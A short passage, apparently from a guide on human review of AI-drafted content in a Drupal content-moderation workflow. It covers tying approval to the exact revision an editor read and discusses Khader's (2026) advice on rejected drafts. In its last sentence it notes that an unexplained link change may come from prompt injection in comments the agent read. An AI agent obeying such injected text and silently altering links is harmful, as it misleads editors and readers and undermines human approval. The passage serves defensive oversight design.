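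Approval should apply only to the revision that the editor read. If the agent saves revision 420 while the editor is reading 419, the site should refuse to publish 420 and should show the editor the new changes. FlowDrop similarly ties an approval to exact inputs.

Khader (2026), in *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop AI Review in Drupal Content Moderation*, recommends treating each rejected draft as a sign that the site's written guidelines for its AI features are incomplete. Khader works for a company that builds such systems. The advice suits drafts rejected for the wrong tone or an outdated fact. If an editor rejects a draft because a link has changed for no apparent reason, a new guideline won't fix the cause, and staff should look for an injection in the comments the agent read.
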